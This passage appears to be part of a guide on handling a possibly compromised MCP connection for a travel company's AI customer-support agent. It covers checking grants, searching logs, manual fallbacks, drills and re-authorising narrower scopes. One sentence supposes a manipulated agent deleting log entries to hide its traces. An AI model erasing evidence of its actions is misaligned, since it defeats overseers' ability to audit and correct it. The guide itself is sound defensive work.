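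The next step is to check the provider's own list of grants. For Microsoft apps, OpenAI advises checking the live grant in Entra, because ChatGPT displays only a record of the last successful approval. Notion's command returns the number of tokens it revoked, so a count of three when the register lists one connection suggests that the register is incomplete.

Somebody should then search the logs from the last clean scan onward, since the change could have happened any time after it. The search should include the vendor's log, because a thief's calls wouldn't appear in the host's. A successful call after the revocation means some access remains. Refused calls mean something is still trying to use the revoked access, perhaps a forgotten overnight job or a thief. Administrators of eligible ChatGPT workspaces can also export records of when accounts connected and disconnected. ASD's ACSC recommends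 that agents have no write access to logs, so that a manipulated agent can't remove the traces. If the vendor won't share its log, the incident record should state that nobody knows whether a stolen token was used.

### A fallback, and practice in using it

The register's fallback is for staff to look up bookings on the vendor's website, but the website may also be unsafe if an intruder has entered the vendor's systems. The company could instead ask customers to forward their confirmation e-mails, or keep its own daily copy of the next few days' bookings, which it would have to protect like the database.

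The fallback also needs enough people. Looking up bookings by hand takes about 15 hours of work a day, so the head of customer support has to find two full-time staff that morning. If nobody has planned for this, managers will press to restore the agent's access before the investigation is finished.

ASD's ACSC advises organisations to test their incident response regularly. Twice a year, on a quiet weekday morning, the travel company could revoke the real database grant, run the test call, let staff answer tickets by hand and then reconnect, timing each step. The measured times would replace the guesses of 4 hours and 1 hour. A drill on a spare connection that reaches only made-up customer records is a sensible first attempt because it interrupts nobody, but it doesn't test the fallback.

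### Restoring access

If the alarm behind a suspension turns out to be false, the owner can lift the suspension and the old approval stands. A revocation ends the approval. The March decision assumed that the vendor's server was secure, and the company now knows that it wasn't. The owner therefore has to make a new case, and the administrator has to read every definition again, save a new baseline and create new credentials. If the vendor can't explain how the intruder got in, the operations director has good reason to refuse approval.

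Reconnecting a tool is also a chance to request narrower access. Buildkite now lets users choose read-only access when they connect its MCP server, but existing connections keep their old access until someone reconnects them. The travel company had asked its vendor for a scope that excludes exports. If the vendor has added one, the company can use it when it reconnects.

When a client needs authorization again, MCP recommends that it request the scopes it held before as well as the new ones, so that earlier work doesn't break. A host that still has `customers:read` stored might therefore request it again after the revocation. The administrator should delete the host's old entry, which is safe now that the revocation is complete, and read the consent screen before agreeing. If the vendor moved its login service during the clean-up, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires the host to register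 with the new service and forbids it from reusing the credentials that identified it to the old one.

Before the agent answers customers again, the administrator checks that the new token can find an invented customer and can't export anything. The old token must still fail. ASD's ACSC recommends giving agents access and independence in stages, so staff could read every reply for the first week. The new record might say:

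> 6 May 2026: We issued a new approval after the revocation of 20 April. The vendor has explained the intrusion and replaced its server's credentials. The agent may use `lookup_customer` with the new scope `customers:lookup`, which excludes exports. Staff will read every reply until 13 May. The old access and refresh tokens failed when we tested them today. Access expires on 5 June.
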